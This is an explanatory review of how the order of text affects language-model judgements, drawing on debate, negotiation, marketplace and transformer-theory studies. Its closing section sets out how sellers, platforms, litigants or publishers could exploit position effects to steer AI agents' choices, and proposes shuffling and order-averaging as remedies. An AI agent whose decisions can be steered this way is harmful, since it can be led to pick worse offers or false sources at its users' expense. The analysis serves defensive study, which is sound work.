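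Unlike the order of documents in a prompt, speaking order changes what later speakers write. It may also change which position has the advantage. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) rearranged opinions that agents had formed separately, and the later ones had more influence, according to the summary in *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026). When Xu and colleagues changed who spoke first, the first speaker had the advantage.

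### A strong agent among weaker ones

Xu and colleagues built teams from two copies of a weaker model and one stronger model. They used ten pairings, such as GPT-4o-mini with Gemini 3 Flash, and 798 multiple-choice questions. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, each reading everything written so far. The majority answer in the last round became the team's answer. In one version, the stronger model spoke first in every round, and in the other it spoke last.

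To measure influence, the researchers first asked each model to answer each question alone. They then looked at the questions on which the strong and weak models had disagreed and the team had settled on one of their two answers, about 45 per cent of the total. The strong agent's influence is the share of these questions on which the team adopted its original answer. The original answers matter because an agent that gives in to the others in its first message ends up in the majority, and would look influential if the researchers counted only what it wrote during the debate.

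| | Strong agent last | Strong agent first |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent's influence | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| Team's accuracy | 66.4% | 68.8% |

The debates were more accurate than the strong model working alone, whichever agent spoke first. Alone, the strong models averaged 62.3 per cent accuracy and the weak ones 41.3 per cent. Speaking first raised the strong agent's influence by 21 points but the team's accuracy by only 2.3. The 21-point shift applies to 45 per cent of the questions, so it changes which side wins on about 9 questions in 100. Some of those changes don't affect accuracy because both answers are wrong, and some lower it because the weak model was right.

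The order effect on influence was about 0.4 points smaller for each extra point by which the strong model's solo accuracy exceeded the weak model's.

A strong agent that speaks last also has to respond to two weak agents, which are copies of the same model and so will tend to agree with each other. The 21 points therefore reflect both the advantage of speaking first and the pressure of a majority. Testing a third order, with the strong agent between the two weak ones, would help separate these effects.

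### Making the strong agent less agreeable

Xu and colleagues then tried to help the strong agent when it spoke last. They told either the strong agent or both weak agents to act high or low in extraversion or in agreeableness, the tendency to accommodate others. The table shows the change in percentage points from the same debates without a personality prompt.

| Personality prompt | Strong agent's influence | Team's accuracy |
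|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, low agreeableness | +9.6 | +1.6 |
| Strong agent, high agreeableness | −11.1 | −5.1 |
| Weak agents, low agreeableness | −4.8 | −2.4 |
| Weak agents, high agreeableness | +3.8 | 0.0 |
| Strong agent, low extraversion | −4.1 | −2.5 |
| Strong agent, high extraversion | −3.0 | −2.2 |
| Weak agents, low extraversion | +3.9 | +0.8 |
| Weak agents, high extraversion | +3.9 | +0.1 |

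Making the strong agent less agreeable recovered a little under half the influence it had lost by speaking last, and about 70 per cent of the lost accuracy. When the researchers also made the weak agents more agreeable, the strong agent's influence rose further, from 68.4 to 71.4 per cent, but accuracy fell from 68.1 to 67.2 per cent, since the weak agents sometimes had something useful to add.

Prompting agents to be either high or low in extraversion reduced their side's influence by 3 to 4 points, so any personality prompt may weaken an agent slightly. Making the weak agents more agreeable had an effect of the same size, so agreeableness may not have caused it. The two results for the strong agent's own agreeableness are too large, and too different from each other, to be explained by a general effect of prompting.

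The prompt is a limited remedy because the designer has to know which agent is stronger. A designer who knows that can let the stronger agent speak first instead, which gave slightly higher accuracy. Making the weaker agents stubborn by mistake will lower the team's accuracy. The prompt is most useful when the designer can't change the speaking order.

### Debates between opponents

The first speaker's advantage does not always last. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) had three agents play a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral American, and tried all six speaking orders. The agents made opening statements, debated for ten rounds and made closing statements, while another model scored each agent's attitude from 1 to 7.

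Speaking order significantly affected the average scores in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. In the opening statements and first rounds, all the agents tended to lean further right when the Republican spoke first and further left when the Democrat did. By the closing statements, their attitudes were mostly the same whether a partisan or the neutral agent had spoken first.

Ten rounds of argument may have weakened the effect of the first statement, but the model's own leanings may also have overridden it. Republican agents usually moved towards the Democrats' position during these debates. Bandaru and colleagues also found that announcing the closing statement shifted the Republicans' attitudes further, so an order effect could have lasted into the tenth round and disappeared only at the end.

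The teams answering multiple-choice questions had less chance to recover, because their agreement had largely levelled off by the fourth round and agents that already agree have little reason to reopen the question. The political agents had opposing roles, which gave them a reason to keep arguing.

*Beyond Inefficiency* (Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold, 2026), a study of the effects of rudeness, also found an advantage to speaking first in debates where two agents tried to convince each other. The agent that started won 68 to 69 per cent of debates with Llama 3.1 405B, 66 per cent with GPT-OSS-120B and 58 to 62 per cent with a smaller Mistral model. The advantage appeared whether the starter argued for or against the proposition, so it can't come from one side having the better case.

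Part of the starter's advantage may come from the rules, because the second speaker has the first chance to concede. If each reply had a one-in-seven chance of being a concession, the average debate would last eight arguments and the starter would win 54 per cent of the time for that reason alone. Starters among the larger models won much more often than that, although the 54 per cent estimate could be higher if concessions cluster at particular turns.

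### The first peer in a list

The experiment in *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) is closer to the case of conflicting documents. Ten copies of a small model answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own over two more rounds. Each copy saw the other nine answers in order of stated confidence, highest first.

In the final round on a set of hard science, logic and accounting questions, copies of Qwen2.5-7B adopted the first-listed answer 79.1 per cent of the time and the most common answer 85.5 per cent of the time. The first figure is weak evidence of primacy, because the first-listed answer was usually also the most common one. About 87 per cent of the copies already agreed in the first round. A copy that followed the majority 85.5 per cent of the time, regardless of position, would therefore match the first-listed answer about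 75 per cent of the time, and more often as agreement grew.

The first peer was also the most confident, so confidence may also explain some of its influence. It may not have mattered much, since 79 to 96 per cent of the initial confidence scores, depending on the model, were the maximum of 100. But Bertalanič and Fortuna never randomised the order of the answers, so their figures can't show how much influence came from being first. They suggest a primacy bias in one appendix but attribute the result to following the majority in another.

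### Listed first or replying first

An agent in a market can appear first in search results or make the first offer. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested both in a simulated market, where assistant agents shopped for customers and service agents represented restaurants or building contractors. An assistant searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, received proposals and paid for one.

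For the search test, the researchers used three identical businesses and changed only their order in the results. The more capable models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed weak option-position bias, choosing each position about equally often. The small model Qwen3-4B favoured the last position, choosing it 57.1 per cent of the time for restaurants and 66.7 per cent for contractors.

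The order in which proposals arrived mattered far more. Every model favoured the first proposal, choosing it between 60 and 100 per cent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some conditions. The weakest preference was GPT-4.1's in the contractor test, where it chose the first proposal 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent. That ratio of 4.5 to 1 is well below the 10- to 30-fold advantage reported in the paper's abstract. The sample may also have been small, since 9 and 2 purchases out of 15 would give these percentages. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain a preference that every model shared.

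### Biased comparison or failure to wait

An assistant might read all three proposals and give the first too much weight, which would be a primacy effect. Or it might pay before the other two arrive, in which case they never enter its context and their position there can't have affected the choice. Bansal and colleagues favour the second explanation and describe the agents as "satisficing", or taking the first option that is good enough.

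The models that always took the first proposal fit this explanation well. GPT-4.1 is harder to classify because it bought from a later proposer in 40 per cent of the contractor purchases, so it must sometimes have waited. A direct test would hold the proposals until all three had arrived, then deliver them together in random order. If a model still chose the first one listed more than a third of the time, its comparison of the proposals would be biased, but if that advantage disappeared, the model had originally bought without waiting for the others.

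Taking the first offer can be sensible when delay is harmful. Suppose quotes for repairing the boiler are equally likely to fall anywhere between £100 and £200, and the tenant can return to an earlier quote. If the best quote so far is p, one more quote will save (p − 100)² ÷ 200 pounds on average. If the time spent getting each quote is worth £5, the tenant should accept anything up to about £132 and otherwise ask for another quote. If getting another quote means another night without heating, and that is as bad as losing £50, even a £200 quote is worth accepting at once.

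The simulated customers had no such reason to hurry, because their benefit was the value of a suitable order minus its price, with nothing deducted for time. An assistant that expected more and possibly better proposals should have waited for them. But if the three businesses in the proposal test were identical, as they were in the search test, the customer lost nothing by taking the first offer. The proposal rates alone therefore don't show how good a later offer would have to be before an assistant chose it.

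Other results from the same market suggest that some models do compare offers. When the assistants were given the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible outcome for customers and did better than choosing at random among businesses that met every requirement. Accepting the first reply would probably not achieve this, unless the assistants had compared prices before asking for proposals.

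Accepting an early offer may do more harm when there are more businesses to choose from. Increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the longer lists led assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose poor proposals then arrived early. They did not test this, and it can't be the whole explanation, because most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw.

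### Opening offers and prices

The first offer can shape later bargaining even when nobody accepts it. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, put 11 buyers and 11 sellers in a double auction, where buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Each agent had a private limit, the most it could pay or the least it could accept. The software chose at random which agent acted next, so either side could make the first offer.

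The rules required agents on the same side as the opener to improve on its offer, and let the other side start at any price. For example, a buyer with a limit of $2.50 could answer an asking price of $3 with a bid of $1.50 and raise it later. But in all but one run with GPT-5.4, the side that moved second began at its own limit, which left it no profit if the other side accepted. In the remaining run, an agent accepted the opening offer immediately.

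The result looks more like a concession triggered by moving second than like anchoring, which is what Struski and colleagues call it. An anchored buyer would bid more when the opening price was higher, while a buyer that always bids its limit would bid the same whatever the opening price. The pattern was partly reversed with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and in some of its runs the side that opened gave up its profit while the other side held out. The study ran each model only ten times, so there are few opening offers to compare.

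In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play both buyer and seller in 100 negotiations and found a correlation of 0.716 between the seller's opening price and the final price. But the seller's production cost varied from game to game. A seller with a high cost has reason to open high and refuse a low final price, so the two prices could rise together even if the buyer ignored the opening offer.

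The negotiators also tended to split the difference between the last two offers. If both sides always did so, the price would settle at one third of the seller's opening price plus two thirds of the buyer's first counteroffer. An opening price £30 higher would then add £10 to the final price if the counteroffer stayed the same. The second offer would count for twice as much as the first, so a strong link between opening and final prices does not necessarily mean that whoever makes the first offer has the advantage.

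In Bianchi and colleagues' experiments, the first player usually won a game about dividing money but often lost one about exchanging goods. When GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 exchanged goods, whichever went second won more than 70 per cent of the games that had a winner. The first player's success in the money game isn't clear evidence of an order effect, because that player also began with all the money.

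*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026) offers a better test because it changes the opening price of a camera directly. The table shows the average final price for three older Gemini models acting as buyers.

| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
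| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

Raising the seller's opening price by $30 increased the final price by about $5 to $15. Letting the buyer open lowered the final price for two models but raised it for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The smaller differences could be due to chance, because there is no measure of how much prices varied between runs.

### When an opening price is information

A buyer is right to give an opening price some weight if the seller knows something the buyer doesn't. Suppose a plumber has inspected a landlord's faulty boiler and the landlord has not. Half of boiler faults cost the plumber £100 to fix and half cost £200. Plumbers open at £300 for 80 per cent of the expensive faults and 40 per cent of the cheap ones. An opening price of £300 therefore doubles the odds that the fault is expensive. The landlord should raise the estimate of the plumber's cost from £150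 to about £167, but raising it to £250 would be anchoring.

The party that reveals this information loses some privacy. In *CalBench* (2026), a test in which agents schedule meetings while trying to protect private details, the first speaker often set the terms by proposing times or ruling them out. But first speakers scored 4.71 on the benchmark's measure of excess privacy loss, compared with 3.78 for later speakers. Their early influence made little difference to the quality of the schedules.

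An experimenter can separate the effect of information from anchoring by telling the buyer that a random draw set the opening price, like the wheel of fortune in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment. A rational buyer would then ignore the number when estimating the seller's cost. To test for primacy, the experimenter would also have to introduce the same random number later in the negotiation and compare the final prices.

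## Why early text can gain influence

One explanation for primacy is based on the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Every later token can therefore draw on the opening words of a prompt, which gives early text more chances to affect what the model computes. This doesn't necessarily make the model more likely to adopt the claims in that text.

### How the first token gets more paths

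Most current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its state. Each layer updates that state using attention, which takes a weighted average of information from the tokens available to it. The weights add up to 1 and depend on content, so "faulty" might have a high weight in the update to "boiler". After the first layer, the states being averaged already mix information from several tokens. The model predicts the next word from the last token's final state.

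In a prompt of three tokens and a model with two layers, information from token 1 can reach token 3 by three paths:

- 1 → 1 → 3: it stays with token 1 in the first layer, and token 3 picks it up in the second.
- 1 → 2 → 3: token 2 picks it up, and token 3 gets it from token 2.
- 1 → 3 → 3: token 3 picks it up at once and keeps it.

Token 2 has only two paths, 2 → 2 → 3 and 2 → 3 → 3, because the mask stops token 1 from attending to token 2. Token 3 has only one path, 3 → 3 → 3.

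Suppose a text has three tokens, and each token spreads its attention weight evenly over itself and the tokens before it. After one layer, each token supplies a third of token 3's state. After two layers, token 1 supplies 11/18 (61 per cent), token 2 supplies 5/18 (28 per cent) and token 3 supplies 2/18 (11 per cent). A third layer raises token 1's share to 79 per cent.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this trend continues even when the weights are uneven. As the number of layers grows without limit, the first token's share of every other token's state approaches 100 per cent, whatever the text is about. The share grows a little with each layer because the function that sets the weights never makes one exactly zero, and the first token can draw only on itself. Limiting each token to a window of recent tokens slows this growth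 but doesn't stop it.

The proof assumes a simplified network with one set of attention weights per layer, limits on the size of the learned weights, no positional information except the mask, and no way for a token's state to bypass attention. The result also concerns the first token, which in a chatbot's prompt is usually a formatting marker or the start of the system prompt. If that token took over completely, it would drown out both the landlord and the tenant.

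### A formula for the early advantage

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calculates the advantage for a limited number of layers. The model again spreads its attention evenly, and the prompt is long enough to treat position as a continuous number x, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Influence here means how much a small change to the input at x would change the last token's final state. With H layers:

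Influence density at x = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) ÷ (H−1)!

With one layer, the density is 1 everywhere, so no position has an advantage. With two layers, the last token draws evenly on every position z, and each z after x already includes x with weight 1/z. Adding up 1/z from x to the end gives ln(1/x), which is large near the start and zero at the end.

The share held by the first tenth of the prompt is the area under the curve from 0 to 0.1. For two layers this is 0.1 × (1 + ln 10), or 0.33. For three layers it is 0.1 × (1 + ln 10 + (ln 10)² ÷ 2), or about 0.60.

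| Layers | Share of first tenth | Share of last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 33% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 0.02% |

After ten layers, the first tenth of the text would hold more than 99.9 per cent of the influence. A model that worked this way could hardly answer a question at the end of a long prompt, so something in real models must counteract the mask.

### Residual connections and position encodings

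Residual connections provide much of the counterweight. They add each layer's input to its output, so a token keeps its existing state and attention only adds to it. In the three-token example, if half of each token's state carries over unchanged, the shares after two layers become 32 per cent for token 1, 24 per cent for token 2 and 44 per cent for token 3, which leaves the middle token with the least influence.

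Chowdhury found the same U-shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights. Training raised the ratio between the highest and lowest points of the curve from about 100 to about 1,000. It also added sharp peaks in influence at the start of new excerpts, which Chowdhury had taken from different documents and joined without marking the joins. The start of a later document may therefore have an advantage of its own.

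Position encodings, which give the model information about where tokens are, can also favour recent text. One type, called ALiBi, lowers the attention a token receives as its distance grows. Suppose its strength is m, so that attention within one layer falls by a factor of e^m for every extra token of distance. Wu and colleagues find that the combined effect of many layers peaks at a distance of roughly:

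Number of layers ÷ (e^m − 1)

With 32 layers and m = 0.1, the peak is about 300 tokens back. Adding layers moves it toward older text, and doubling them puts it about 600 tokens back. Doubling m instead strengthens the decay, which moves the peak toward newer text, about 145 tokens back.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove a separate result about each of these three parts of the design. They consider the share of influence held by an opening stretch of any length:

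- With a causal mask, adding a layer never reduces that share.
- Strengthening the residual connections never increases it.
- Adding a position encoding that favours recent tokens never increases it.

The proofs assume that, on the whole, later tokens draw on later text than earlier tokens do, which was very nearly true in the models tested. The result on position encodings applies directly to ALiBi. RoPE, a more common encoding that rotates the numbers used to compute attention, fits the result's conditions less closely.

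Residual connections don't always prevent the first token from dominating. Herasimchyk and colleagues show that if attention contributes the same fraction in every layer, the first token still dominates given enough layers. Later tokens keep some influence only if attention's contributions shrink fast enough from layer to layer for their sum to stay finite.

Researchers measured how much attention contributed in each layer of ten trained models and used this to predict which positions in the prompt would have influence. On average, the predicted influence would have to move by 9 per cent of the prompt's length to match the measured influence. The figure was 62 per cent when the prediction left out residual connections, and 60 per cent when it assumed a fixed, equal mix of attention and residual connections. The researchers also strengthened or weakened attention in six models, and the theory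 correctly predicted the direction of the change in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that a model's design shapes which positions have influence, but it doesn't rule out training as a cause, because training helped to set the contributions they measured.

### What training adds

Training can create a position bias or strengthen one that the design already favours. Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the label of a matching item in a list of eight. When the match was equally likely to be anywhere in the list, deeper networks favoured earlier items more. When it was always at the beginning or the end, networks with position encodings learned to favour both ends, but a network with only a causal mask learned to favour just the beginning, because the mask made that bias easier to learn than a bias towards the end.

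Ordinary text may train models to favor both the beginning and the end of what they read, since predicting the next word sometimes requires a detail from far back and sometimes one from the previous sentence. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, simulated these two needs by training GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 words. Models that had to repeat the whole list, in any order, did so almost perfectly but tended to start with the first word. Models that had to repeat only the last few words favored the end of the list. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks recalled the beginning and end better than the middle.

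The tendency to start with the first word isn't strong evidence of better memory for early words, because even a model that can recall every word has to start with one of them. The researchers also disabled attention in layers where most of it went to the first token. This removed the early advantage but often also harmed recall of the rest of the list, so the effect wasn't limited to primacy.

Models may also learn primacy from people. Wang and colleagues suggested this to explain why ChatGPT favoured labels near the top of a list. People often put the most important point first, and a model could learn to expect that. But Morita (2025), in *Emergence of the Primacy Effect in Structured State-Space Models*, points out that the experimenters always numbered the shuffled labels from the top, so ChatGPT may have favoured low numbers, which are more common in text, rather than early positions.

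Tuning on human preferences could also contribute. Developers often guide this stage of training with a reward model, which scores answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports position bias in strong reward models. Language models trained with them could learn the same bias, but this finding doesn't show that they do.

Studies of other biases disagree about how much tuning matters. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) found that tuning on instructions or human preferences generally increased biases in reasoning and choice. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) swapped the tuning data of two models and traced their biases mainly to pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that models other than Qwen almost never followed misleading cues before tuning, and that tuning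 amplified a weak internal pattern three- to fivefold. These findings are compatible if tuning brings out existing tendencies, but none of the studies measured primacy between conflicting claims. A direct test would give a model the same counterbalanced documents before and after tuning.

### The same mask, different directions

If the causal mask were the main cause of primacy, only models with a mask should favour early text. Salvatore and colleagues compared GPT-2 with T5, whose encoder lets each input token draw on the tokens both before and after it. They also tested a recurrent network, which has no masked attention but reads one token at a time and updates a running summary.

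Morita compared S4, a state-space model, with an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. S4 also keeps a running summary but updates it by a different rule. Each model read up to 256 numbers and then had to identify which numbers in a second series had appeared in the first. The task was too easy for transformers, so it could not reveal any bias in them.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2025) tested larger trained models. They repeated one token several times in random text and ended the prompt with that same token. They then measured which of the tokens that had followed its earlier appearances the model expected next. Averaging over thousands of random texts removed the effect of particular words.

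| Model | Type | Task | Position favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Transformer with causal mask | Repeat a list | Early |
| Recurrent network | Running summary | Repeat a list | Early |
| T5 | Transformer with unmasked encoder | Repeat a list | None |
| S4 | State-space | Recognise numbers | Early |
| LSTM | Running summary | Recognise numbers | None |
| Falcon3-Mamba 7B | State-space | Continue a repeated token | Early |
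| Mistral 7B | Transformer with causal mask | Continue a repeated token | Late |
| Gemma 2 9B | Transformer with causal mask | Continue a repeated token | Middle, or late with more repetitions |

The mask explanation predicts the contrast between GPT-2 and T5, although the two models differ in other ways too. The rest of the table fits it less well. S4 favours early items without using attention, so primacy doesn't require masked attention. Mistral has a causal mask but favours late items, so a mask doesn't guarantee primacy. The LSTM reads in order and shows no preference, so reading in order isn't enough either.

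Networks for document search depart even further from the prediction. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) examined eight networks before they had any training in search. The encoders, which normally have no causal mask, leaned mildly towards early text, while the decoders, which have one, leaned towards late text. However, these networks summarise a whole text as one list of numbers, which is a different task from answering a question.

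The direction can also change within a single model. In *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025), Veseli, Chibane and colleagues hid a relevant passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. When the prompt filled up to half of the context window (the maximum length a model can process), models did better with the passage at either end than in the middle. In longer prompts, the advantage of the beginning shrank or disappeared, while the advantage of the end stayed about the same. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that a Qwen3 model performed almost equally well across positions in English but not in Arabic, Japanese or Spanish. DeepSeek-V4 performed almost equally well across positions without writing out any reasoning.

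The mask stays the same when a prompt's language or length changes, so it can't explain these differences by itself. It may still create a constant bias towards early text that other influences can outweigh.

### From influence to belief

The theories above measure how much a model's internal state changes, not whether the change favours a claim. Suppose the landlord's account comes first and contains an obvious lie. Replacing the lie with something plausible might change the model's verdict, so the lie has a lot of influence, but it discredits the landlord. A measure of influence would treat this account the same way as one that convinced the model.

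Veseli and colleagues paired each reasoning question with a simpler question about a fact it depended on. When the model answered the simpler question correctly, the position of the passage made little difference to its reasoning. Difficulty finding the fact therefore seems to explain most of the position bias in that test. It is less likely to explain the order effect in Han and colleagues' health experiment, where models had only two documents to read.

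Experiments that disable parts of a model come closer to showing a cause, but they haven't tested which claims a model adopts. Bajaj and colleagues disabled induction heads, the parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. In 13 of 16 comparisons, this weakened copying more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen parts did. Copying doesn't easily explain why a model favours the earlier of two claims, since removing a repeated phrase from Fitch's documents didn't weaken that preference.

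### Whether biased conclusions are unavoidable

*Bias by Necessity* (Wu, Guo and Yiu, 2026) argues that causal masking makes primacy, anchoring and order effects mathematically inevitable, but its theorems don't show that a model must reach biased conclusions.

They define primacy bias as any difference in answer probabilities between a sequence and its reverse, so a model that always sided with the last speaker would count as having it. They therefore prove only that some rearrangement of some input changes some probability, however slightly. A good model's probabilities should change in this way, because "the tenant blamed the landlord" and "the landlord blamed the tenant" contain the same words but mean different things. The proof also assumes that the model's output depends on position, and the conclusion would follow from that assumption even without a mask.

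A supporting result, which depends on the mask, is that earlier tokens always receive more total attention than later ones. The proof assumes that any later token gives equal attention to the two tokens being compared, which is true if attention is even but not in general. Suppose token 2 gives 10 per cent of its attention to token 1 and 90 per cent to itself, and token 3 gives 5 per cent to token 1, 90 per cent to token 2 and 5 per cent to itself. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so it receives 1 + 0.1 + 0.05 = 1.15 in total, less than the 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 that token 2 receives.

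The theorem on anchoring sets a minimum for the information an answer carries about an irrelevant number that came before the question. Wu, Guo and Yiu estimate this minimum at 3.2 nats or more for a typical model. But a choice between two answers, such as a verdict for a landlord or a tenant, can carry at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, so the estimate can't hold there. More generally, a number can affect a model's internal state in one layer without affecting the answer, because later layers can cancel the effect.

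Their last theorem is about how many runs it takes to remove order effects by averaging a model's answers over every possible order. Two accounts need two runs, but ten documents need 3,628,800. The theorem also shows that sampling takes far fewer runs, since 100 random orders bring the typical error down to 5 percentage points or less. It doesn't cover other methods or rule out a model that needs no correction. For example, a model with a causal mask could count the reports for and against a claim and reach the same total in any order.

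The experiments in *Bias by Necessity* provide some evidence of primacy. In 12 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, an irrelevant number tended to have more effect when it appeared earlier among eight sentences. The theory also predicts stronger primacy in longer prompts, but Veseli and colleagues found that primacy weakened as prompts filled the context window.

In a matching study of 289 people, an irrelevant number had more effect when it came before the background information than when it came after. Wu, Guo and Yiu report a standardised difference of 0.52, within their predicted range of 0.35 to 0.55, but their published averages and spreads imply about 0.79, which is above that range.

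### A test that would connect the mask to belief

The causal mask could plausibly lead a model to favor the account it reads first. If the landlord's account comes first, the model can interpret the tenant's account in light of it, but it can't reinterpret the landlord's words in light of the tenant's. This resembles Asch's idea that listeners fit later words to a first impression.

An experimenter could test this in a model with public weights that reliably favours the first of two equally good accounts. They would stop the second account's tokens from attending to the first account, but let the question and the answer attend to both. Every word would keep its place and its position encoding. The experimenter would then measure the first-position advantage and the log-odds shift with and without the block, using both orders of the accounts.

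If the first account gains its advantage by changing how the model reads the second, blocking the connections between the two accounts should reduce primacy. If primacy stays the same, it must have another cause, perhaps how the model uses each account when it processes the question and writes the answer. The experimenter should also block a similar number of connections in unrelated text and check that the model can still restate both accounts. Otherwise, primacy might shrink only because the block damaged the model's ability to read.

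## Whether order can be exploited, and what reduces its influence

An order effect becomes a security problem when someone who gains from a model's answer can choose where their text appears. The argument that models are vulnerable in this way has four premises:

1. The order of the material changes the outcome.
2. An interested party can control its own position.
3. That party can predict which position will help.
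4. The advantage survives differences in quality and source.

Earlier sections support the first premise in many settings. Whether the other three hold depends on who wants the advantage and how the service uses the model.

### A seller who replies fastest

In the simulated market built by Bansal and colleagues, every model favoured the first proposal to arrive. A seller could exploit this by replying quickly, without knowing which model the customer uses. For example, if a landlord's AI assistant asks three plumbers for quotes, a plumber whose software replies within a second could gain an advantage. If the assistant pays as soon as the first quote arrives, it never sees the others, so it can't choose a better one.

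An assistant is more likely to choose on quality when it compares a full list. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) had 28 models choose between pairs of real New York hotels, with each pair shown in both orders. Five models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, chose the first hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time, whatever its price or rating. A booking site could sell almost any hotel to people using those five models by listing it first. The other 23 did not choose by position alone, though one still chose the first hotel 80.7 per cent of the time.

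Some models respond very strongly to differences in product ratings or prices. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), which tested 17 models, o4-mini favoured the higher-rated product by 81.2 percentage points and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper one by 93.2.

Kireyev's estimates allow a rough calculation of how much more a hotel could charge if it were listed first. GPT-5.4's log-odds of choosing a hotel fall by 7.02 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the price. If first place adds 0.5 nats to those log-odds, the first hotel could charge e^(0.5 ÷ 7.02), or 1.07, times as much as an otherwise identical rival and still have an even chance of being chosen over it. Qwen3 30B-A3B is less sensitive to price, with a figure of 0.40 instead of 7.02, so the same position effect would let the first hotel charge 3.5 times as much.

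### A litigant who files first

If a court uses a model to draft its decisions, the court's software sets the order of the prompt, so filing first doesn't guarantee first place. Even a litigant who could choose a place would have trouble knowing which to take, because in Suttle and Lillis's legal test, four of the 12 set-ups with a clear lean favoured the first party and eight favoured the second.

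If first place changes the chance of winning by d percentage points, up in some models and down in others, and p is the probability that the court's model favours the first party, then:

Expected gain from going first = (2p − 1) × d

With p at 4 in 12 and d at 10 points, going first costs the litigant 3.3 points on average.

A litigant who knows the model and the prompt can do much better by running practice cases in both orders. But that knowledge can go out of date. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash's bias among products on a page switched from the bottom row to the top row between its preview version and its official release.

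Having the stronger case doesn't fully protect a side from order effects. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared an original machine-learning research design with a flawed version, and often picked the original in one order but not the other. The correct picks weren't just lucky guesses, because when Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in only one order, its explanation identified the flaw 92.0 per cent of the time, compared with 75.7 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5. A model can be able to identify the flaw in an argument and still choose that argument when the order changes.

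### A publisher who seeks the top search result

Publishers can try to raise a page's rank, but so can their competitors, and a service may reorder the results before its model reads them. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images using retrieved passages, and traced their primacy effect to the first passage slot. When the right passage came late, the most common failure was to use a wrong passage, typically one of the first two wrong ones in the list. A model could therefore use a false page at the top instead of a correct one further down.

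Position matters less when only one document contains an answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, changing that document's position among 20 changed GPT-5.2's accuracy in English by at most 2.1 percentage points, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B by 6.8. Neither figure measures the effect of position when the other 19 documents contradict the one with the answer.

A publisher's document also has the same rank for many different models. If some favour the first document and others the last, the gains and losses partly cancel. A high rank can still help, because a service that passes only the top three results to its model gives the fourth no influence, whichever position the model favours. Publishers therefore have good reason to aim for a high rank without having to predict order effects.

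The vulnerability argument is therefore strongest for the fast seller and for a platform that presents products to a model whose choices are known to depend on position. It fails for a litigant who doesn't know the model. Being left out of the results may harm the publisher more than being placed badly in them.

### Changing the order or running both

The easiest remedy is to shuffle the material so that an interested party can't control its position. A model that favours the first account will still do so, but chance will decide who benefits. Over many cases this is fair to landlords and tenants as groups, but an individual tenant may still lose because the landlord's account happened to come first.

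Shuffling can also destroy information, so the software should keep replies after the messages they answer, attach corrections to what they correct, and state any dates. It can then shuffle the items whose order carries no information.

Running both orders and averaging the answers deals with each case separately. Suppose the landlord's account is worth 1.2 nats towards blaming the tenant, and the tenant's account is worth 0.8 nats the other way. The correct log-odds are 0.4. A model with strong primacy adds 0.9 nats in favour of whoever comes first:

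| | Landlord first | Tenant first | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds that the tenant is to blame | 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3 | 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Probability | 79% | 38% | 60% |

The two bonuses cancel, and the average is correct.

Suppose the tenant's account also includes an inspector's report worth a further 1.4 nats in the tenant's favour, which the model gives no weight in either order. The correct log-odds are now −1.0, a probability of 27 per cent, but the model's answers and their average stay the same. Averaging gives each piece of evidence the mean of its weights in the two orders, so evidence with zero weight in both still has zero weight in the average.

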